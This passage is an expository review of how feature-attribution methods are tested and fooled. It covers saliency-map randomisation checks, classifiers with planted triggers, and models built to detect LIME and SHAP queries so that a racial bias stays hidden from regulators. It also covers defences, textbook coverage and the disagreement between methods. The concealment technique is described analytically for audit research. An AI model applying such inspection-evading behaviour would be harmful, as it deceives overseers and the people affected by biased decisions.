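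Hedström and colleagues report that both variants make the test more reliable. The second handles the objections about noise and layer order well. A method that returns noise gives equally disordered maps before and after the network is randomized, so it does not improve its score, and no trained layers remain beneath the randomized ones. Whether either variant answers Yona and Greenfeld is less clear, because a random network's map that picks out the single object in a photograph may be just as orderly as the trained network's map.

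Researchers have not settled on a replacement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier called HiT, much as Adebayo and colleagues described it, with the absolute rank correlation. The similarity after randomisation is low, which the paper presents as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Critics had warned against this inference, because low similarity shows that the map depends on the weights, and noise would also produce it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the published shortcomings and keeps the test as a "complementary diagnostic tool". Yet it also compares configurations of its own method, a variant of LRP, and calls the one with the lowest similarity "best", appropriately in quotation marks.

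### Planted triggers

In every test described so far, with the partial exception of the espresso and the baboon, nobody knows what the correct map is. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) addressed this by training an image classifier to give a particular wrong label whenever a certain trigger appears. They planted twelve triggers of three types, namely small patches, changes of visual style and natural objects. Because the reason for the wrong label is known, an explanation that works should point to the trigger.

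Casper and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on networks with deliberately planted faults. They gave each method images that already contained the trigger for the fault, an advantage no real user would have, but the methods still often failed to pick it out. The comparison was a preliminary step in a paper mainly about tools that generate new images to discover triggers without first seeing an example. It tests whether a method highlights the right part of the picture. The randomisation test cannot show this, because a method's output may change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong part. However, a network with a planted fault may not resemble one that went wrong by accident.

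### A sentence for a textbook

Short versions of the 2018 result are easy to get wrong. "Saliency maps fail sanity checks" is false, because the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. "Integrated gradients fails" leaves out the signed scores. "Guided Backpropagation does not depend on the model" was a fair reading in 2018 and is too broad since Yona and Greenfeld. Adebayo and colleagues themselves hoped for a stepping stone towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". A version that respects all of this, and would fit under the "Disadvantages" of a chapter on saliency maps, is:

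*On standard image-classification tasks, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM draw almost the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights, so a convincing map from either is no evidence that the network has learned anything.*

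## Models that hide their bias from LIME and SHAP, 2019–2020

The saliency-map tests of 2017 and 2018 examined networks whose makers were not trying to hide anything. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, first posted in November 2019) considers a company that wants to use a biased model for decisions about bail, parole or credit and hide the bias from a regulator. The regulator can send the model inputs and read the outputs but cannot look inside, so it runs LIME or SHAP and refuses approval if race turns out to matter. The paper describes models that decide real cases by race and usually pass this inspection.

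### Three models that agree about every applicant

For tabular data, LIME alters an input by adding random noise to each number, while Kernel SHAP replaces some values with typical values from the rest of the data. Neither checks whether the new combination makes sense, so many of the inputs they send to the model are off-distribution, such as a 19-year-old loan applicant with thirty years of employment.

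Suppose a lender's records have two columns that are always equal. Column $x_1$ is 1 for members of a minority, and $x_2$ is 1 for residents of a district where all members of the minority live and nobody else does. Half the applicants are $(1,1)$ and half are $(0,0)$. The table compares three models of risk, with Kernel SHAP scores for an applicant at $(1,1)$.

| Model | Output at (1,1) | Output at (0,0) | Output at (1,0) | Output at (0,1) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
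|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $10x_1-9x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 10 | −9 | 5 | −4.5 |

The three models agree on every real applicant, and all rate the whole minority as risky. The scores in each row add up to 0.5, as completeness requires, but the split between the columns depends only on the outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, inputs that no applicant has. An owner can set those two outputs to anything without changing any real decision. With the second model, the minority column scores zero. LIME's noise almost never leaves the two input values equal, so LIME would recover the weights of whichever model the owner chose.

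Shapley values can even credit a column that affects no applicant's prediction. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal for every applicant, and a third column holds a coin flip. The model returns the coin's value if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and their common value otherwise. For an applicant with a 1 in all three columns and an all-zero baseline, each column's Shapley value is one third.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* states a theorem that generalizes this freedom. If a function's values are fixed only on a surface inside a larger space, one can extend the function to the whole space and freely choose its slopes at right angles to the surface. In the lender's case, the surface is the line $x_1=x_2$, and the plain gradients of the three models are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(10,-9)$. Gradient methods therefore have the same problem, although they never query a generated input.

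### What the experiments found

Slack and colleagues used three datasets. COMPAS holds criminal histories and risk scores for 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. For each dataset they wrote an extreme rule that used only one sensitive feature, which was race in COMPAS, the white share of the population in Communities and Crime, and gender in German Credit. The finished model followed this rule on inputs that looked real and a harmless rule on inputs that looked generated. The harmless rule used one or two columns of random zeros and ones as decoys in the first two datasets, and the loan rate as a percentage of income in German Credit.

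The table shows how often the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in the explanation on held-out cases, and how often the finished model still made the same decision as the biased rule on real cases.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same decision, model built against LIME | Same decision, model built against SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 100% | 91% |
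| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested | 100% | 80% |

In one COMPAS case, the change moved LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and its coefficient for the decoy from 0 to 0.42. Two decoys worked about as well as one against LIME.

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, and Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, the requirement that feature attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline value. When no single feature accounts for the whole difference, SHAP has to divide it among several. With two decoys, the harmless rule returned 1 when exactly one of them was 1, so neither decoy explained much by itself.

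A second reason is that SHAP's queries are harder to recognise. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the experiments and found that the model separated real inputs from generated ones with a balanced accuracy of 99% for LIME's queries and between 71% and 85% for SHAP's. Some of SHAP's generated inputs differ from a real record in only one column. When the model mistakes one of these for a real record, it applies the biased rule, and race shows up in the explanation. The model also mistakes some real records for generated inputs and applies the harmless rule to them, so when it was built to hide its bias from SHAP, a quarter of its decisions on Communities and Crime no longer matched the biased rule.

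The paper's introduction overstates the result by claiming that the explanations flag the sensitive feature for none of the test cases. Against SHAP, the concealment failed in 16% of COMPAS cases with one decoy and in 33% with two. *Bias Goes Undercover*, a newsletter summary, wrongly describes the systems as biased on one feature or on two. The biased rule always used one feature, and only the number of decoys varied.

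Changing the methods' settings did little to expose the bias. The concealment worked equally well across a wide range of LIME's kernel widths, and it worked better when SHAP used an all-zero baseline. However, a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The experiments used Kernel SHAP and the tabular version of LIME without binning numerical features, so they don't directly test every SHAP method.

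Other researchers had already produced false explanations in other ways. Ghorbani and colleagues altered single photographs without changing the network. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, also altered photographs, but to produce a heat map of their choice, so that a picture of a dog got the heat map of a cat. They traced the effect to the curvature of the surface on which the network's output stays constant, and showed that smoothing the network while computing the explanation largely undoes it. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, instead retrained the network with a penalty on its maps, which made the maps misleading across a whole validation set and lowered accuracy by about 2%. One of the methods they fooled was Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomisation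 tests. The theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) helps explain why such retraining is possible.

### More realistic queries

The obvious remedy is to query the model on inputs it cannot distinguish from real ones. Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, trained a generative network on the real records and used it to produce LIME's perturbed copies. Ordinary LIME never ranked the sensitive feature first, while the new version did so in 99.7% of COMPAS cases and 61% of German Credit cases, but only 2% of Communities and Crime cases. These figures assume that the model's owner expected ordinary LIME. When the owner had the same generator, the figures fell to 83%, 17% and under 1%. Discarding the least realistic copies helped, and on Communities and Crime it brought the sensitive feature into the top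 ten of 100 features in more than 80% of cases, even when the owner had the generator.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, tried three other generators and also gave the model's owner access to them. ("Dieselgate" was the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised an emissions test and ran more cleanly during it.) The best generators made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit but, again, not on Communities and Crime. They attribute this to that dataset's columns, many of which are shares that must add up to one. A generator is unlikely to reproduce such a strict relation, so its copies remain recognisable. They also found that IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling without fitting a regression, was already quite robust.

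The defence is therefore weakest where the columns depend on each other most strongly, which is also where ordinary sampling produces the strangest inputs.

### Uncertainty and detection

Another reply, *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), introduced Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP that attach a measure of uncertainty to each score. The researchers covered the parts of handwritten digits that an explanation ranked highest and asked 31 people to identify the digits. People made errors 30.7% of the time with Bayesian LIME and 25.7% with ordinary LIME, so the Bayesian version had picked out more informative parts. Measuring uncertainty helps with the random variation between runs, but it does less about a dishonest owner, because uncertainty from sampling shrinks as the number of queries grows, whether or not the queries are realistic. For the second model in the lender's example, an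 analyst could become very certain that the minority column scores zero.

Carmichael and Scheirer instead tried to detect the deception. Their auditor collects real records and compares each of the model's outputs with its outputs for the most similar real records. If the outputs look much more abnormal on the generated queries than on real inputs, the auditor suspects deception. The auditor can then discard the abnormal queries and compute the explanation from the rest, which made race the top-ranked feature again on COMPAS.

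Detection depends on the threshold for "much more abnormal". For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 caught every dishonest model without flagging an honest one. For LIME, the range was only 0.11 to 0.12, because an honest COMPAS model scored 0.11 and a dishonest Communities and Crime model scored 0.12. An auditor who does not already know which models are honest could hardly place a threshold between them. Carmichael and Scheirer also note that some of the realistic-sampling methods have limitations. One variant of LIME, for example, needs an expert to write the constraints by hand and works only on discrete data.

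### Marginal or conditional sampling

Kernel SHAP usually treats absent features as independent of the known ones, a shortcut called marginal sampling. Conditional sampling instead fills in absent features with values that are plausible given the known ones, as Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP requires.

In the lender's example, conditional sampling removes the owner's freedom entirely. With nothing known, the expected prediction is 0.5. Once either column is known to be 1, the other must be 1 too, and the expected prediction is 1. Whichever column arrives first gets 0.5 and the other gets nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives

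$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25 .$$

This holds for all three models, because the calculation never uses the outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

The drawback of conditional sampling is that $x_2$ scores 0.25 even though the first model never reads it. In an audit, race would get a nonzero score under a model that uses only income, wherever race and income are correlated. Some auditors would welcome that as a warning about proxies, but they could no longer tell from the score which columns the model uses. A developer looking for a bug in the code will usually want marginal sampling. Conditional sampling also requires estimating the relations between columns, and the results on Communities and Crime suggest that these estimates can be very poor. A simpler option is to treat columns that always move together as one feature. In the example, the pair then scores 0.5 under every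 model, but its columns get no individual scores.

### The defences in 2025 and 2026

Choosing which inputs to query has become a research field of its own. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, sorts the alternatives to random sampling into selective, approximation-based, neighbourhood-based and distribution-based strategies. The user's choice of strategy determines which inputs the scores are based on.

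*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) replicated the COMPAS result with nearly identical figures, then proposed multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The product identified race more reliably than either method alone over a range of conditions. But nobody had built a model to deceive the product, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the comparison. Also, if LIME gives race a score of zero, as it did in the 2019 example, the product is zero whatever SHAP finds.

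Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid generated queries altogether. They list among the assumptions behind LIME and SHAP that a model responds to altered data as it does to real data. Their method uses predictions the model has already made to learn how much each feature value reveals about the output. They constructed a scenario with one feature that predicted the model's behaviour and one that did not. Their method classified both correctly, and neither SHAP nor LIME did. Although they designed the test themselves, it indicates that the standard tools were still vulnerable in August 2026. Their method shares a drawback of conditional sampling. Because it measures what a feature reveals, it should give equal credit to two columns that are always equal, whichever one the model reads.

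*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 proof that a model's owner can present fair-looking explanations for an unfair model, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model itself. The survey concludes that there is a theoretical limit to what any post-hoc method can guarantee, but allows that such audits can still be useful in practice.

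### Dishonest owners and honest users

A student could learn from the 2019 paper that an explanation cannot clear a model of bias if the model's owner has a motive to cheat and the model can recognise the explanation method's queries. It is sensible to ask for other evidence too, such as the training data or the model's decisions on real cases. Simply counting those decisions by group would have exposed the biased rules in the experiments. On COMPAS, the rule labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else, which an auditor would have seen by tabulating real predictions by race. A subtler model, whose bias runs through several correlated features, would be harder to catch this way.

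The other lesson is that explanations can differ even when people explain their own models in good faith. Suppose two teams each fit a model to the lender's records. One uses linear regression with a tiny penalty on squared weights, which splits the weight evenly between the two columns, so Kernel SHAP gives 0.25 to each. The other grows a decision tree that splits on only one column, so that column gets 0.5 and the other gets 0. The models agree on every real applicant, but their explanations differ because the two training procedures happen to produce models that behave differently where there is no data.

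*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019), posted a month before the paper by Slack and colleagues, examined the consequences of LIME's random perturbation when no dishonest owner is involved. Later results also suggest that perturbation can cause problems without deception. The honest COMPAS model in Carmichael and Scheirer's test scored 0.11 because it gave abnormal outputs on LIME's queries. When Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja explained ordinary models with more realistic copies, SHAP's scores hardly changed but LIME's changed considerably, though some of that change may come from LIME's general instability.

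A student who learns only about dishonest owners may conclude that the problem disappears when the analyst and the owner are the same person. It doesn't, because the analyst's own scores still depend on inputs that never occur. The shortest statement of the 2019 result that I would call correct has to mention those inputs:

*LIME and Kernel SHAP query a model on unrealistic inputs, so a model can decide most real cases by race alone and still get explanations that usually put an irrelevant feature first.*

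## How books of 2019–2022 took in the first negative results

Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* reached version 1.0 on 21 February 2019 and version 2.0 on 4 March 2022. The three saliency-map experiments were public before version 1.0, and Slack and colleagues posted their biased models between the two versions. Version 2.0 covers all four results. Molnar reports them as drawbacks near the end of a chapter, and two of his summaries contain mistakes that could change which method a student trusts.

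### What each version added

The book's changelog gives a date for every release. Few entries concern attribution methods.

| Version | Date | Changes that bear on attribution methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 August 2018 | Section on LIME for images |
| 0.7 | 21 November 2018 | New drawback of Shapley values: features have to be independent |
| 1.0 | 21 February 2019 | None (proofreading and polishing) |
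| 1.1 | 23 March 2019 | None |
| 2.0 | 4 March 2022 | SHAP chapter, start of a part on neural networks |

The first edition came out four months after the randomisation tests, but it had no part on neural networks, where the tests would have belonged. Because the book did not yet teach saliency maps, leaving out their failures did little harm. The Shapley drawback of November 2018 mattered more, because it gave readers of the first edition at least a short warning about the off-distribution inputs that Slack and colleagues exploited a year later.

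The changelog is a rough guide. Its entries for version 2.0 list new chapters and corrected formulas but none of the negative results, which were added in the text of the chapters. Some dates are also doubtful. An entry under March 2019 mentions a counterfactual explanation method that Molnar and others published in 2020, so it probably includes later additions.

The repository of the book's Japanese translation preserves the source from between the two editions. It already has a SHAP chapter, which was included in the website but not in the e-book's file list. It also has a file on feature attribution for neural networks, but Molnar had switched it off in the build settings, and the introduction to that part of the book marks the topic "IN PROGRESS". The scripts for the unfinished chapter include one for edge detection. Adebayo and colleagues had compared saliency maps with an edge detector,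 so Molnar may already have been planning to use their result.

### Kernel width as a lesson

*Local Surrogate (LIME)*, a copy of an early version of Molnar's LIME chapter, contains a criticism that he demonstrated himself. The copy includes the section on images, so it dates from August 2018 or later. Molnar explains that, for tables, LIME draws its altered copies around the centre of the training data rather than around the case it is explaining, which he calls problematic. The Python software sets the kernel width, the $\sigma$ in LIME's formula, to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from and says that nobody has a good way to find the best width.

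His example has one feature. The model's output is $(x+2)^2$ up to $x=1$ and $10-x-0.05x^2$ beyond it, so the curve climbs steeply to a peak near 1 and then declines slowly. Molnar explains the prediction at $x=1.6$, just past the peak, with kernel widths of 0.1, 0.75 and 2. Whether the explanation gives the feature a negative effect, a positive effect or none depends on the width.

A simpler calculation shows why. The model returns about 8.39 at $x=1.5$ and 8.16 at $x=1.7$, so a line through these two points falls by 1.16 per unit. At $x=-0.4$ and $x=3.6$, two units on either side of $x=1.6$, it returns 2.56 and 5.75, so the line rises by 0.80 per unit. Each line describes the model correctly over its own range. A user who accepts the software's default gets one line without knowing that the other exists.

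Molnar put this example in the part of the chapter that explains how LIME works, before the application to real data and the list of advantages. A student who learns the method from this chapter therefore also learns that its answer can change sign. The template would have let him save the failure for the disadvantages, but he made it a central lesson for at least a few paragraphs.

Verena Haunschmid takes a more trusting approach in her section on images. A network wrongly labels a photograph "electric guitar", and she writes that it "still behaved reasonably" because the part LIME highlighted could belong to an electric guitar. She judges the explanation by whether it looks right. Two months after the section entered the book, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency maps look right even when the network's weights are random. They did not test LIME, but their objection to judging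 explanations by appearance applies to any heat map.

### The saliency chapter of the second edition

By version 2.0 Molnar had finished the chapter on pixel attribution, his term for saliency maps. It covers the plain gradient (his "Vanilla Gradient"), DeconvNet, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. DeconvNet is an earlier method, similar to Guided Backpropagation, that drops negative signals as they pass back through the network.

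Right after explaining the plain gradient, Molnar describes how it fails on flat functions. His example has two inputs with weights −1 and −1 and a bias of 1, and he says the output equals the sum of the inputs until it levels off at 1. But a ReLU unit with those weights and that bias returns $\max(0,\,1-a-b)$, which falls from 1 to 0 as the sum grows. The output matches his description only if a further step subtracts it from 1. His point about the zero gradient still holds despite this error.

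The worked example also undermines the methods. Molnar applied the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM to a network's classifications of three images. The network classified a dog next to a copy of his book as a greyhound with 35% probability, a bowl of ramen as a soup bowl with 50%, and an octopus as an eel with 70%. For the dog, the plain gradient highlighted the animal and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book, which Molnar says "makes no sense at all". For the soup, SmoothGrad highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlighted the eggs and the upper part of the bowl. Molnar writes that "we just do not know" which of these the network really used.

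This is better teaching than showing only successful maps. But Molnar's reaction to the dog relies on the standard he later questions. The network gave its answer only a 35% probability, so it might well have been responding to the book, in which case Grad-CAM would be right. He concedes that he can't reject even an absurd-looking map with strong confidence.

He discusses the published negative results in the list of disadvantages, which follows three advantages. One of the advantages is that there are many methods to choose from.

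Molnar correctly summarises Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment with altered photographs. But he introduces it by saying that pixel attribution methods "can be very fragile". A student could conclude that a better method would solve the problem, although Ghorbani and colleagues had traced the fragility to the network.

Molnar correctly describes the two networks in the constant-shift experiment of Kindermans and colleagues and notes that they have the same predictions and the same gradient. He then says that the explanations changed and that the researchers "looked at DeepLift, Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients". A reader will take these to be the methods that failed. But a Vanilla Gradient map shows the gradient, which Molnar has just said is the same for both networks, so it cannot have changed. He leaves out gradient times input and LRP, which did fail, and does not say that the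 result for integrated gradients depended on the baseline.

Molnar correctly reports which methods passed and which failed Adebayo and colleagues' random-weights test. He lists integrated gradients and gradient times input among the methods tested but does not give their results, perhaps because Adebayo and colleagues did not class them as passing or failing.

His definition of Guided Grad-CAM makes the result hard to understand, however. Earlier in the chapter he tells readers to multiply a Grad-CAM map by the map from another method "such as Vanilla Gradient". Both of those methods passed, so his definition doesn't explain why Guided Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues tested the version made with Guided Backpropagation, which had the clearest negative result of the period and which the chapter never explains.

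Molnar then writes that the sanity-checks paper "itself has found some criticism" from Tomsett and colleagues, who found that the metrics for scoring saliency maps are inconsistent. He concludes, "So we are back to where we started". But Tomsett and colleagues did not criticise the randomisation test, and their work does not affect the finding about Guided Backpropagation. If anything, it makes the randomisation test more useful, because a student has fewer other checks to rely on.

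Sundararajan and Taly had already criticized the test in 2018, and Yona and Greenfeld had objected to its choice of images in 2021, but Molnar cites neither paper. His reference list does include Ancona and colleagues' proof about groups of features, and Nie and colleagues' theory that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input. He discusses neither result in the chapter, so a search of the bibliography would wrongly suggest that he covers them.

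The mistakes all make the evidence look less conclusive than it was. A careful reader of the original papers would come away with a fairly definite recommendation to avoid Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM for judging what a network has learned, and to prefer the plain gradient if the map has to depend on the weights. Molnar's reader learns that the plain gradient passed one test, apparently failed another, and that the test it passed is in dispute. Molnar calls this "a very unsatisfactory state of affairs" and asks researchers to stop inventing saliency methods and examine how to evaluate them. The request is reasonable, but in 2022 the evidence supported a firmer conclusion. Molnar's next paragraph, on software, recommends a toolbox and lists Guided Backpropagation among its methods without reminding readers that the method had failed.

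### SHAP, the marginal choice and the evil data scientist

The SHAP chapter ends with five drawbacks, in this order: Kernel SHAP is slow; it ignores dependence between features; TreeSHAP, a fast version for models made of decision trees, can give unintuitive scores; the drawbacks of Shapley values also apply; and people can use SHAP to mislead, for example by hiding racial bias.

Two of the five entries concern the same choice, between marginal and conditional sampling, which comes up for every version of SHAP. Molnar writes that Kernel SHAP gives too much weight to unlikely data points, and that TreeSHAP solves this by using conditional expectations but can then give a nonzero score to a feature with no influence on the prediction. Both statements match the lender's example, but listing them separately makes them look like faults of two algorithms, as if a user could avoid one by switching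 to the other. Molnar's own worked example runs TreeSHAP with marginal sampling, an option he found in the software and not in the paper.

Molnar writes that it is possible "to create intentionally misleading interpretations with SHAP, which can hide biases", and cites Slack and colleagues. He adds that this is not a problem for the data scientist who creates the explanations, and would even help an "evil" one. It is a problem for the people who receive the explanations, because they cannot be sure the explanations are true.

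Molnar is right to warn the recipients of explanations, but misidentifies who is deceiving them. In the scenario that Slack and colleagues describe, the company that built the model is cheating, and an honest regulator runs SHAP. The attack is therefore a problem for people who create explanations, such as auditors, consultants, and hospitals that bought their models from someone else. An analyst could also mislead people about a model that has not been rigged, by choosing a baseline or sample that gives a flattering picture. Molnar's wording fits that case, not the one that Slack and colleagues describe.

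He also misses an easy connection between two points in his own text. He explains how Kernel SHAP builds its altered records and that some of them are unlikely, and after a page of scores and plots he mentions that SHAP can hide bias. The unlikely records make it possible to hide the bias. One sentence linking the two points would have taught readers the mechanism and warned honest analysts.

The chapter's example is a random forest that predicts the risk of cervical cancer. The changelog for version 2.0 corrects a logistic regression that predicted "Healthy" while the text discussed "Cancer", and a similar mix-up in another chapter. In his notes on the following edition, Molnar writes that he had miscoded the outcome in the cervical cancer dataset, "so all interpretations were reversed". The SHAP plots came from a separate Python notebook, so the error may not have affected them. The error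 lasted through two editions of a popular book, so a reversed explanation of cancer risk can apparently still sound sensible. This is a stronger argument against judging explanations by plausibility than anything in the list of disadvantages.

### Two more books and what their dates allow

The second edition of Hall and Gill's *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability* came out in 2019. Slack and colleagues first posted their paper attacking LIME and SHAP in November of that year, so its absence from the book would not be a sign of neglect. *Explanatory Model Analysis*, by Przemysław Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski, came out in 2021, when the paper had been public for more than a year. The saliency-map results were old enough for either book to include, but they are relevant only to a book that teaches saliency maps.

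### A book about limitations

A seminar in Munich produced *Limitations of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, a book about where these methods fail. Students wrote the chapters, and Molnar supervised at least some of them. According to Emanuel Renkl's outline in the opening chapter, *Introduction*, four of the fourteen chapters briefly introduce methods, and nine investigate particular problems with them. This reverses the proportions of Molnar's template.

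Most of the methods are not attribution methods as this subject defines them, because they describe a whole model and not one prediction:

- Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. The students examine what happens when features are correlated and whether the curves allow causal conclusions.
- Accumulated local effects are an alternative for correlated features. Here the topics include the choice of intervals and models whose output moves in steps.
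- Permutation feature importance shuffles one feature and measures the loss in accuracy, and a related method refits the model without the feature. The chapters cover correlated features and the choice between training and test data.
- LIME is the only attribution method. After an introductory chapter, one chapter studies how the neighbourhood affects explanations of tabular data and another studies how the sampling step makes the weights unstable.

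The seminar book omits saliency maps, Shapley values and SHAP, so it has no natural place to discuss the experiments on saliency maps. It examines LIME's weaknesses, as Molnar had with his kernel-width example, but at greater length, and leaves out the rest of the attribution literature. The LIME chapters begin with Gruber and Kopper's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, which conventionally presents LIME as a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Their fellow students then criticize the method in later chapters.

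Even Renkl promises too much in the introduction to his book. He retells the well-known LIME story about a classifier that mistook huskies for wolves because of snow in the pictures, as evidence that explanations help with debugging. He also states that interpretation methods "ensure causal relationships, robustness, reliability and establish trust and fairness". In the same chapter he lists conditions that make the methods unreliable, such as many features or strong interactions. A student who reads only the introduction could easily remember the promise and miss the nine chapters that qualify it.

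### Failures rewritten as advice

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) chose a third format in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. They describe thirteen pitfalls under eight headings, with a solution for each and open questions for most. The paper is closer to a practitioner's manual than to a textbook chapter. In the introduction, they warn that the methods produce a seemingly meaningful description of a model but "do not indicate whether something is amiss".

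One pitfall is assuming that a single method suits every question. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 random features and a target unrelated to any of them. The model overfitted, meaning it learned accidental patterns in a small training set. SHAP showed that the model used a number of the features, while permutation importance on fresh test data showed that none of them helped. Both results are correct, since SHAP measures what the model relies on and permutation importance measures what improves its predictions. An analyst who used only the SHAP chart to learn about the world would have wrongly concluded that some features were related to the target. Molnar and colleagues recommend writing down the goal of the interpretation before starting the analysis.

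Several pitfalls concern dependent features. Molnar and colleagues note that a model's predictions are highly uncertain on off-distribution inputs, but they do not rule out using them. Such inputs are the wrong choice for learning how the model treats real cases, but can be the right one for learning how it behaves outside them. Molnar and colleagues are clearer on conditional sampling than the SHAP chapter of the second edition. They say that marginal methods are true to the model, that conditional methods show associations in the data, and that neither can replace the other. They advise practitioners to first check for dependence with a measure that also detects non-linear relations, and to interpret strongly dependent features jointly, which would also have defeated the dishonest lender.

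They also warn that a feature with no true effect can have a Shapley value that shows one by chance, especially when the training dataset is small. They illustrate the problem with a partial dependence curve for a feature with zero effect, computed from a random forest trained on 100 points. A single curve can mislead, but refitting the model ten times on new samples shows how much of the curve is noise. For permutation importance and partial dependence, they recommend repeating the computation over several fitted models whenever the question is about the world rather than one particular model. Doing the same would help the two honest lenders whose equally good models produced different explanations.

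Presenting failures as pitfalls with solutions also has limits. Molnar and colleagues leave saliency maps mostly out of scope because those depend on the type of model, and none of the thirteen pitfalls covers deliberate deception. Every solution requires an analyst who wants the right answer and has access to the data, the model and the training process. A regulator who receives a model from a company has perhaps one of the three. The format also works only where good advice exists. Practitioners can check their features for dependence, but no comparable step repairs Guided Backpropagation, which they have to stop using for some purposes.

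The three Munich texts are not independent, since Molnar wrote the textbook, supervised the seminar chapters and led the work on the pitfalls. They disagree on one point, however. Renkl wrote that interpretation methods ensure causal relationships, but Molnar and colleagues call causal readings a pitfall. To show this, they generated data in which three of five features do not cause the outcome, and fitted a linear model that explained 94% of the variance. Its coefficients were 0.329, 0.323, −0.327, 0.342 and 0.334, and the last three belong to the non-causal features. For a person one unit above average on every feature, marginal SHAP would return those same five numbers.

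## Evidence that explanation methods disagree, 2022

Molnar and colleagues advised analysts to write down the goal of an interpretation before choosing a method. Many analysts instead run several attribution methods on the same prediction and must decide what to do when the results conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often the methods conflict and how people choose between them. They did not tamper with the models or inputs, so their results concern everyday use of these methods.

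### What counts as a disagreement

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies in technology and finance, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees came from the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, so other data scientists may see disagreements less often.

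Nearly all of them (24 of 25) said the raw scores of two methods are not directly comparable. They looked instead at which features rank highest (21), whether those features count for or against the prediction (19), the order of the top features (18), and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score (16).

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the $k$ features with the largest scores, ignoring sign, in explanations $a$ and $b$, and let $R_a(i)$ be the position of feature $i$ in explanation $a$. Feature agreement and rank agreement are

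$$\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|\{i\in T_a\cap T_b:\ R_a(i)=R_b(i)\}|}{k}.$$

Sign agreement counts the shared features that have the same sign in both explanations, and signed rank agreement counts those with the same sign and the same position. The other two measures apply to any $n$ features that the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which, when there are no ties, equals

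$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i\big(R_a(i)-R_b(i)\big)^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

For the model $10x_1+x_2$ at $(0.1,5)$, the plain gradient is $(10,1)$, which ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values with baseline 0 all give $(1,5)$, which ranks $x_2$ first. Each feature moves by one position, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and Spearman's rank correlation is $r_s=1-12/6=-1$, the lowest possible value.

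The table gives all six measures for this example. The last column shows the average result for two random rankings of seven features with random signs, as a baseline for judging the experiments.

| Measure | Gradient against gradient times input, $k=2$ | Random rankings of seven features, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | 1 | 0.36 |
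| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | −1 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0 | 0.50 |

Feature agreement is 1 in the example only because $k=2$ includes every feature. With $k=1$ it would be 0.

### How much the methods disagreed

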